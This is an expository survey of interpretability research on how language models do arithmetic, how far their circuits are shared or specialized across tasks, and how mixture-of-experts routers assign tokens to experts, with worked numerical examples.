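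*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are not really different, because both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. Whether two networks have learned one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an "addition module" that similarly solves smaller sums in parallel on a set of circles. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 6 + 8 is 4.

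### Heuristics in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =", focusing mainly on Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for most of the performance on each operation.

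Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. To see how such rules can combine, suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those that end in 8. Only 158, the right answer, gets a higher score from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

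The circuit as a whole has a reported faithfulness of 0.96, which is based on the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any answer. This is different from accuracy. If the right answer scored 19 and a wrong one scored 20, the ratio would be 0.95, but the model would answer incorrectly. The ablations are more convincing because they measured accuracy. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where that heuristic applies, and usually lowered it less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy would make sense if each answer depends on several heuristics.

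Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the rest were also important for at least one other operation. In public snapshots from Pythia's training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. Induction heads, by contrast, form in a fairly short period. However, the researchers defined the types of rule by looking for patterns they could recognize, so they might have missed a more systematic method hidden in the neurons' combined activity.

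### One sum through two pathways

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed on an 18-layer model. The method approximates the MLP neurons with a much larger set of features, each active only occasionally and often easy to interpret, and then estimates how the features affect one another on a given prompt. Using features avoids some of the problems that superposition causes for studies of single neurons.

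For 36 + 59, the model used two pathways at once:

- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers that end in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for adding such numbers, which leads to one for a sum that ends in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so that is the answer. In this simplified picture, the rough pathway's estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85. Neither pathway needs to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, as people learn to do at school. When asked how it got the answer, though, the model described the school method.

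The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also useful outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which amounts to calculating 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has the same function in both settings.

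Both pathways depend on features that act like entries in a table, one with approximate numbers and the other with exact last digits, so they are more similar in kind than they first appear. An induction head differs more clearly, because it applies one rule to any tokens. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every multi-layer model they studied, so a language model that does arithmetic in this way very probably contains both kinds of mechanism.

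### Parts that more than one task uses

If every task had its own circuit, a complete description of a model would be almost as complex as the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect-object task with one that looks very different, using GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The second task's prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them.

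The circuits for the indirect-object and colour tasks had 32 heads between them, and 25 were in both, an overlap of 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads, or an overlap of roughly 0.04. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to choose what to copy. In the indirect-object task, the model must avoid the repeated name, while in the colour task the repeated object points to the right colour. The colour task therefore relies on three "content gatherer" heads, which pass on information from the question, instead of the inhibition heads.

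The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours. Its inhibition heads were active, but they didn't single out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% without introducing new mistakes. The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the model itself did not become better at the task. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the indirect-object circuit predicts.

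Merullo and colleagues chose the two tasks because they expected both to need similar processes. They also point out that tasks don't always share circuit components, since a circuit in GPT-2 small for judging which number is greater has essentially nothing in common with the indirect-object circuit.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked whether a model uses the same heads when a prompt describes a task in an instruction as when it illustrates the task with examples. They identified "lexical task heads", whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. If the task is finding antonyms, such a head might produce "opposite" or "reverse". In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for both styles of prompt. Similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different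 ones.

The definition of a lexical task head was fairly loose, requiring only that one of the head's top ten words match a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of prompts. The causal test is stronger evidence. Adding the heads' average activity from either style of prompt to a bare prompt such as "Japan:" made the model more accurate, while activity from a related but different task did not have the same effect. One head produced words for "cities" when the task was to name a capital and for "companies" when it was to name a manufacturer. Because two tasks can share a head that does different things for each, overlap between their sets of heads may overstate how much the tasks have in common.

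### Selection and coverage

A single well-tested circuit shows that ordinary training can produce a distinct mechanism that people can describe, but it can't show how much of a network consists of such mechanisms, especially because researchers choose cases that are likely to work. Wang and colleagues chose the indirect-object task partly because a simple procedure solves it. Nikankin and colleagues traced their circuits using only prompts that the models answered correctly. Researchers also do more work on cases that are already popular. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, partly because its results can be compared with existing research on the circuit.

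Estimates of how much a circuit explains apply to single tasks and vary widely. Lexical task heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples a biased sample and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A low success rate could mean that the rest of the model is less modular, or only that current tools cannot detect its parts. Comparing circuits across many tasks with automatic methods can reduce this selection bias, and training transformers with very few non-zero weights can make circuits easier to find.

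## Do different tasks use different parts of a language model?

Some recent studies automatically trace many tasks in the same language models and measure how much the tasks depend on the same units, but their conclusions seem to conflict. Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) report that language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning rely on largely separate neurons, much as they rely on separate networks in the human brain. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) find that removing the circuit for one task can damage an unrelated task just as badly.

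### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

Activation patching, which swaps a unit's activity between two inputs, needs a separate run of the model for each unit. Han and colleagues studied models with between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, so it would have been far too slow. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every swap from two runs of the model and one gradient calculation. Take the prompts "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". The score of each neuron is

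attribution = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would rise if the neuron's activity rose slightly. If a neuron has an activity of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Swapping in the activity from the "key" prompt should therefore lower the preference for "are" by about 0.3. A neuron scores about zero if it has no influence on the answer or responds equally to both prompts.

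The estimate assumes that a neuron's effect is linear, so it can be badly wrong when the effect isn't. Suppose raising a neuron's activity from 0 to 1 raises the preference for the right answer by 1, and raising it further has no effect. If its activity is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, the swap would lower the preference by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. With five points, at activities of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the average is 0.6 and the score is 1.2, which is much closer to the true effect. Li and Subramani used this refinement, while Han and colleagues used the simpler version.

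Both versions miss neurons that a task needs but that respond the same way to both prompts. A neuron that recognizes addition problems would be equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it would score zero even if the model couldn't add without it. The method finds the neurons that affect which answer the model gives within a task. If tasks also share neurons for more general work, such as recognizing the format of a question, the method can make the tasks look more separate than they are.

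### Forty-six tasks in four groups

Han and colleagues built 46 tasks from pairs of prompts like these and ran them on six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task belongs to a domain that neuroscientists associate with a particular brain network. The language tasks test grammar and word meaning, and the formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and code. The physical tasks include judging whether an object floats, and the social tasks cover people's emotions, beliefs and roles. For each task, the researchers summed each neuron's score over all examples and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals.

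They then compared the sets for each pair of tasks and ran ablations. In an ablation, the model worked on one task while the researchers took the neurons that mattered most for another task and replaced their activity with their activity on the alternative version of the problem. They counted an answer as correct only if the model preferred the right continuation for both versions, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

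| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

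Over all task pairs, the overlap averaged 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them, and the ablations lowered accuracy by 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. The within-domain averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 pairs. If the four domains were weighted equally, the average overlap within a domain would be about 11% and the average loss about 19 points.

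The evidence for specialization is strongest for language, which shows a clear double dissociation from the other three domains. Removing language neurons hardly affected other tasks, and removing the neurons of other domains lowered scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Removing the neurons of other domains lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, about half the drop from removing social neurons, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

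In one example, the researchers asked a model with 32 billion parameters how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model still reasoned correctly about the rubber band but made grammatical mistakes. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but reached wrong conclusions. This is only one question, and the researchers removed the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% to make the effect visible.

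### What an overlap of 3% means

An overlap of 3.0% sounds like almost nothing, but it is far more than chance. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the six models, has about 2.29 million MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 2,294. Two random sets of this size would share

2,294 × 0.001 ≈ 2.3 neurons

which is a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05%. An overlap of 3.0% means about 134 shared neurons, or 6% of each set, and an overlap of 12.9% means about 524, or 23% of each set. Tasks from different domains therefore share about 60 times as many neurons as chance would predict.

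Some of this overlap could arise because the important neurons in all four domains were concentrated in the middle and later layers, and two sets drawn from the same few layers will overlap more. If both sets came from a fifth of the model's layers, chance would produce about 11 shared neurons, an overlap of 0.25%. For chance to produce a 3.0% overlap, both sets would have to come from a pool of only about 39,000 neurons, which is less than a layer and a half. Concentration in the same layers therefore can't account for the whole overlap, so some neurons must matter for tasks as different as arithmetic and guessing emotions.

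The amount of sharing also depends heavily on how many neurons one counts. The table shows the overlap at four cut-offs, averaged over the six models. The last two columns show how much accuracy one of those models, Qwen2.5-32B, lost after ablation, averaged over the four domains with equal weight.

| Neurons counted for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random sets | Accuracy lost within domains (points) | Accuracy lost across domains (points) |
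|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Among the top 5% of neurons, tasks from different domains share nearly as many neurons as tasks from the same domain, and removing one domain's neurons lowers scores in the other domains by about 17 points. Han and colleagues conclude that specialization is concentrated in the most important neurons. This seems right, and it means that the four domains are separate only in those neurons. Many tasks share the much larger number of neurons that matter less for any one task.

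### Checks on the four groups

The four groups might reflect differences between the prompts rather than anything the model has learned. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the method on GPT-2 small, which is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. GPT-2 was right on 77% of the language items but on less than 10% of the others, mostly because it preferred the same continuation for both versions of a problem. Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. When they left out the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6.

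This shows that the prompts and the method don't automatically produce the four groups, but not that the ability to reason produces them. GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size and training, and if a model responds to two prompts in the same way, attribution patching has little difference to measure.

Tasks from one domain also tend to use similar words, so the researchers compared the prompts using four standard measures of similarity in wording or meaning. They grouped the tasks by each measure and by neuron overlap, then scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, and the best of the four measures scored 0.39. After the researchers adjusted for prompt similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains. But the remaining effect was about a third as large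 with the measure based on whole sentences as with the other three, so similar meaning probably explains part of the pattern.

These checks compare prompts, while attribution patching measures activity just before the answer. All nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, so they could share neurons that help write numbers even if the calculations had nothing in common. This explanation is less likely because the tasks include sums in both digits and words, and Han and colleagues report that different formats use the same neurons. It is harder to rule out for the physical tasks, because seven of the nine share a template with two worked examples.

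The comparison with the brain is the least secure part of the argument. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists believe about each brain network, and they note that many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. They also told the clustering algorithm to return four groups. The results support dividing these 46 tasks into roughly four families, but it is still a hypothesis that the human brain would divide them the same way.

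### Whole blocks or single neurons

Li and Subramani asked two questions about circuits that earlier studies had mostly skipped. Does a model use the same units for every example of a task? And does a task's circuit matter more for that task than for others? They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They ran the same procedure on large units (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and on individual MLP neurons:

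1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, score all units and keep the top 10%.
2. Define the task's circuit as the units that are in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.
3. Measure reuse, the average share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit.
4. Set the circuit's activity to zero and measure how much accuracy the task loses. Do the same with the circuits of the other five tasks, and subtract their average effect. The result is the specificity gap.

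They scored the units with integrated gradients and with a related method, relevance patching, which calculates the gradient differently.

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity gap (points) | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 26.8 |

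Circuits made of heads and blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific. Neuron circuits were specific, but so inconsistent that in a model with 240,000 neurons, a reuse of 3.9% would put only about 940 of the 24,000 neurons in one example's top 10% in the task's circuit.

The sizes of the units explain much of the result for heads and blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 units. For every task, at least 20 of those 24 were MLP blocks on average. Any two circuits in this model therefore contain most of the same blocks, and removing either one disables most of the model's MLP neurons, which would probably damage performance on unrelated tasks too. Circuits also share units in models with many more heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 units belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads sent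 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it has a general role.

Addition was the exception, because it had heads and blocks of its own. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and blocks that addition did not share with another task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

Circuits of heads and blocks look even less informative about tasks because they depend more on the scoring method. The circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Neurons differed much more between tasks. The two methods also agreed poorly on neurons, with an overlap of 0.16, but different tasks shared almost none, apart from the two sets of science questions.

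Low overlap between sets of neurons is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because the sets had very different sizes. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard science questions had 173 neurons and the one for object colours had 6,874, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 2.5%. The ablations are better evidence, and they show only partial separation. For addition and the three multiple-choice tasks, removing another task's neurons eliminated 26% to 31% of the same model's accuracy, while removing the task's own neurons eliminated between 55% and all of it.

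Superposition might explain why neuron circuits vary so much between examples, since a task could use the same features every time but appear to use different neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activity as a larger set of features, with few active at once. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits and equally specific, but average reuse rose only from 9.4% to 17.3%. Most of the rise came from addition, where reuse went from 4% to 41%, so the superposition explanation seems to fit addition but not the other tasks. However, the autoencoders failed to capture between 6% and 53% of the variation in the model's activity, depending on the layer, so they may have missed recurring features.

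### Language as a separate system

Neuroscientists have argued most strongly for a separate brain network in the case of language, although some dispute this. Linguists draw a related distinction between formal competence, such as grammar and word forms, and functional competence, such as reasoning and knowledge of the world. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether models use different mechanisms for the two. They used five tasks of each kind and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they defined the circuit as the smallest set of top-scoring edges (connections between attention heads and MLP blocks) that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

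If language had its own network, the formal circuits would overlap a lot with one another and very little with the functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal circuits, and 0.11 both between functional circuits and between the two kinds. All three are well above the roughly 0.005 expected for two random sets of 1% of the edges. But the difference between 0.15 and 0.11 is small, and clustering the circuits by overlap did not separate the formal ones from the functional ones.

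Hanna and colleagues also tried a different test, running the circuit for one task on another task. They measured its performance as

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(corrupted))

where *m* is the score on the task, and "corrupted" means that all activity comes from an alternative prompt with a different answer. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. On this test, formal circuits were better at other formal tasks than at functional ones, and functional circuits were better at other functional tasks. This can happen even when circuits share few edges, because the overlap counts every edge equally while a few shared ones may do most of the work.

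The contrast with Han and colleagues is informative because the two studies used very similar language tasks. Both tested subject-verb agreement, words like "any" that depend on a negative, plurals of invented words, and categories such as "roses are flowers". Han and colleagues found ten times as much overlap among language tasks as between language and other domains. However, the two studies examined different units, and three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks tested versions of the same rule, that a noun must agree with "this" or "these". Such similar tasks raise the average overlap within a domain.

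Another way to find language units is to copy a method from brain imaging. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Setting these neurons to zero harmed the models' language abilities. Han and colleagues report mixed results from extending the same approach to reasoning.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that this approach finds a language network. A few neurons in language models have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to pick them. Even rounding these neurons' values can ruin a model's performance, so they argue that setting them to zero would harm the model whether or not they had anything to do with language. The objection applies less to Han and colleagues' results, because attribution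 patching also requires a neuron to influence the answer, and removing the language neurons they found left reasoning almost intact.

### Overlap before training

If the groups of neurons reflect what a model has learned, an untrained model should not have them. To test this, Li and Li (2026), in the preprint *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch twice and ran attribution patching at every step. They used 14 tasks modelled on those of Han and colleagues (eight on language, two on social reasoning and four on physical reasoning) and kept the top 1% of neurons, or 983.

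Two of the language tasks tested agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun, one with regular plurals and the other with irregular ones. Before training, when the weights were still random, these two tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons, or about 150, compared with about 10 expected by chance. A third version, which put an adjective before the noun, shared less than 3% with either of the others.

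The attribution formula suggests how a random network could produce this. In the regular and irregular tasks, the last word before the answer differs between the two versions of a prompt, for example "that" and "those". Any first-layer neuron that happens to respond differently to these words will do so in both tasks. In the adjective task, an adjective comes between this word and the answer, so the last word is the same in both versions and the first layer has little or no difference to respond to. In the untrained model, about 40% of the top neurons for the regular and irregular tasks were in the first layer, and none were for the adjective task. But Li and Li found that inserting a random word instead of an adjective did not have the same effect. This explanation wouldn't predict that result, and they leave the cause open.

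This weakens one inference from the overlaps reported by Han and colleagues. They attribute the grouping to optimization, because neural networks have no energy budget like the brain's to favour specialized neurons. If a random network already gives similar tasks overlapping sets, part of the overlap within a domain comes from how the prompts are built. Comparison with GPT-2 can't measure this part, because GPT-2 is a trained model. A better baseline would be an untrained copy of each large model, tested on the same prompts.

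The result is much weaker evidence against the main conclusion, because it concerns only one pair of nearly identical tasks in one domain. The shared neurons were also mostly in the first layers, whereas those in the large models were mostly in the middle and later layers. An untrained model has no accuracy to lose, so the accuracy lost after ablation must reflect something the models learned.

The small model's later development fits the account of Han and colleagues quite well. The overlap between the regular and irregular tasks rose from 14% after one step to 54% after 85, mostly in two sudden jumps. Only about 10% to 22% of the neurons in a task's set at step 85 had been in it at step 1. The physical tasks never formed a lasting group, and the model had not begun to learn them. Li and Li suggest that groups form only in domains the model is learning, which is close to what Han and colleagues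 concluded from GPT-2.

Li and Li also argue that interference between tasks can't be the origin of the division, because the division exists before learning. This claim is too strong, since most of the overlap appeared later, when interference could have played a part. Their evidence comes from very early in training. By step 85 the model had processed about 180 million tokens, while large pretraining runs use trillions. The two training runs also differed in numerical precision, and some patterns appeared in only one of them.

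### Which explanations of the disagreement hold up

The size of the unit explains most of the conflict. When Li and Subramani changed the unit but kept the same models, tasks and ablations, the specificity gap rose from 0.7 points to 29.4. Suppose an MLP block has 10,000 neurons, of which 50 are crucial for addition and another 50 for grammar. Removing the block destroys both abilities, while removing either group of 50 destroys only one. A study of blocks would therefore correctly find that the two tasks share a part, even though a study of neurons would correctly find that they don't. Both studies that looked at neurons found that the most important ones differ between tasks.

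Merullo and colleagues had earlier found that two tasks in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of their attention heads. Li and Subramani point out that a shared unit may be part of a common algorithm or may simply be something that every task needs. The overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues also changed individual heads, and this improved the model in the way their proposed algorithm predicted, which is partial evidence for a common algorithm.

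The kind of ablation doesn't explain the conflict. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments, replacing activity with its average instead of zero, and found a specificity gap of 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 for neurons. Han and colleagues tried three kinds of ablation on Qwen2.5-32B, and each caused larger losses within domains than across them.

But the size of the effects depends heavily on the ablation method. When Han and colleagues swapped in activity from the alternative prompt, performance within a domain fell by about 18 points on average. It fell by about 4.5 points when they used average activity and about 5 when they used zero. The swap adds information that points to the wrong answer, while the other two methods only remove information. So changing the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons can mislead the model fairly easily, but the model usually answers correctly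 without them. For physical reasoning, replacing their activity with its average lowered performance by only 1.8 points.

The choice of tasks and items probably affects the numbers without reversing the result. Nine kinds of arithmetic and three versions of one grammar rule make domains look more unified than a varied set of tasks would. Prompt details also matter. In the multiple-choice tasks, Li and Subramani made the alternative prompt by reordering the options, so a circuit for science questions mostly shows how the model connects an answer to its letter, and very little about how it arrives at the answer. About 85% of a task's top neurons changed when Li and Li changed the answer word in artificial prompts. But none of this explains why circuits made of blocks overlapped even between addition and science questions.

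The studies also differ in how they treat individual examples. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over a whole task, so a neuron that scores 10 on one example in a hundred and zero on the rest has the same total as one that scores 0.1 every time. Their sets could therefore contain neurons that the model always uses, neurons that matter a lot in a few cases, or both. Some of the neurons must be generally useful, since removing one task's set also harmed other tasks in the same domain. But Li and Subramani found that most of the neurons important on any one example were not the ones that recur across examples. They suggest that a circuit may be better understood as varying from input to input than as a fixed part of the network.

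This could change with scale. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, while the smallest model Han and colleagues tested had 24 billion. A larger model may have enough neurons to handle every example of a task in the same way. Measuring reuse in those larger models would test this.

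## What routing shows in mixture-of-experts models

Studies of ordinary language models disagree about specialization largely because they count different units. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers define one unit before training by replacing the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller blocks, called experts. They usually don't assign the experts particular jobs, so training determines what each one does.

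Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto described an early mixture-of-experts model in their 1991 paper *Task Decomposition Through Competition in a Modular Connectionist Architecture*. Several small networks, the experts, competed to learn each training example, while a gating network learned how much to rely on each one. The system had to either identify an object in an image or give its location. Different experts took over the two tasks, and each task tended to go to the expert whose structure suited it. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto also noted that there are usually several ways to divide a problem, so another system might have split this one differently.

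In current language models, the experts in a layer usually all have the same structure, and there are far more than two tasks to divide among them. The design is mainly meant to save computation.

### How a layer chooses its experts

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a language model with eight experts in every layer. At each layer, a token goes through four steps:

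1. **Scores.** The router multiplies the token's hidden state (the list of numbers that the layer reads from the residual stream) by a table of weights with one row per expert. This gives each expert a score, *s*.
2. **Top-*k* choice.** The *k* experts with the highest scores run, and the others do nothing. In Mixtral, *k* is 2.
3. **Softmax.** The layer turns the chosen experts' scores into weights that add up to 1, using *w*ᵢ = *e*^*s*ᵢ / Σ *e*^*s*ⱼ, where the sum covers only the chosen experts.
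4. **Weighted sum.** The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds the results to the residual stream.

Take an invented layer with four experts, of which two run, and a token whose hidden state is (2, 1).

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Weight after the top-2 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

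If expert 1 outputs (4, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer adds about (2.9, 0.5) to the residual stream. Experts 3 and 4 use no compute for this token.

Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give a common version:

balancing loss = λ*N* Σ *f*ᵢ *p*ᵢ

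Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of routing places that went to expert *i*, *p*ᵢ is the average probability the router gave it before the top-*k* cut, and λ sets the strength of the loss. If every token in a batch has the hidden state (2, 1), the softmax over all four scores gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and experts 1 and 2 each get half of the places. Without λ, the loss is 4 × (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.24) = 1.76. If half of the tokens had the same scores in reverse order, each expert would get a quarter of the places and the loss would fall to 1.

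The models that appear most often in these studies vary a lot in size:

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 7 billion | 1.3 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6, plus 2 that always run | 16 billion | 2.4 billion |
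| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |

### Topics or tokens

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts had specialized by subject by counting how many tokens from different text sources went to each expert in the first, middle and last layers. The distribution was very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. Routing was more regular for particular tokens, such as "self" in Python code and indentation, each of which often went to the same expert. Neighbouring tokens shared their first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time in the middle layer, compared with 12.5% by chance.

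In 2024, Fuzhao Xue and colleagues reported in *OpenMoE* that routing depended mostly on the identity of the token, whatever its context, while the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers reported that texts from different domains activated different experts. These were short analyses in papers that introduced new models. Researchers returned to the question in 2026 with a wider range of models.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) tested the *OpenMoE* claim that routing depends little on context by putting the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. In gpt-oss-20b, the two contexts used mostly the same experts in the first layer but shared fewer in later ones. A six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think that OpenMoE's training was too short for this dependence on context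 to develop. Two examples are thin evidence, but the result makes sense because the residual stream begins with little more than the token itself, and attention heads add information about the context layer by layer.

The Mixtral result might also be due to how its experts were initialized. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that they probably started as copies of an existing model's MLP blocks, which would make them slow to diverge. But *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models using a similar measure. The text sent to each expert came from the various sources in roughly the same proportions as in the whole collection.

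Other measures do show domain preferences. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones in five models. Texts with more similar hidden states used more similar experts, and two texts from the same collection tended to have more similar hidden states than two from different collections. Better data has therefore not settled the disagreement from 2024.

### Similar hidden states go to similar experts

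Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that these patterns follow from the first step of routing. The router only multiplies and adds, so a small change in the hidden state can produce only a limited change in the scores. For two tokens with hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂, and a router with weights *P*,

‖*P h*₁ − *P h*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖

The double bars around a list of numbers stand for its length, and ‖*P*‖ is the largest factor by which the router can multiply the length of a difference between two hidden states. In the four-expert example, ‖*P*‖ is about 2.61. A second token with the hidden state (2.1, 0.9) is 0.14 away from the first, so its scores can differ from the first token's by at most 0.37. They actually differ by 0.35, and the router selects the same two experts for both tokens.

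This simple bound is too loose for real models, so the paper proves a tighter one. Hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions. If Π keeps only the part of a hidden state that lies along those directions, then

‖*P h*₁ − *P h*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*Π‖ × ‖Π(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖ + ‖*P*(*I* − Π)(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖

The last term covers all the other directions (*I* leaves a hidden state unchanged) and is small when the data hardly vary along them. So two tokens that are close along the directions that matter must have close scores, and the limit on the difference between their scores is tighter when the router responds less to those directions.

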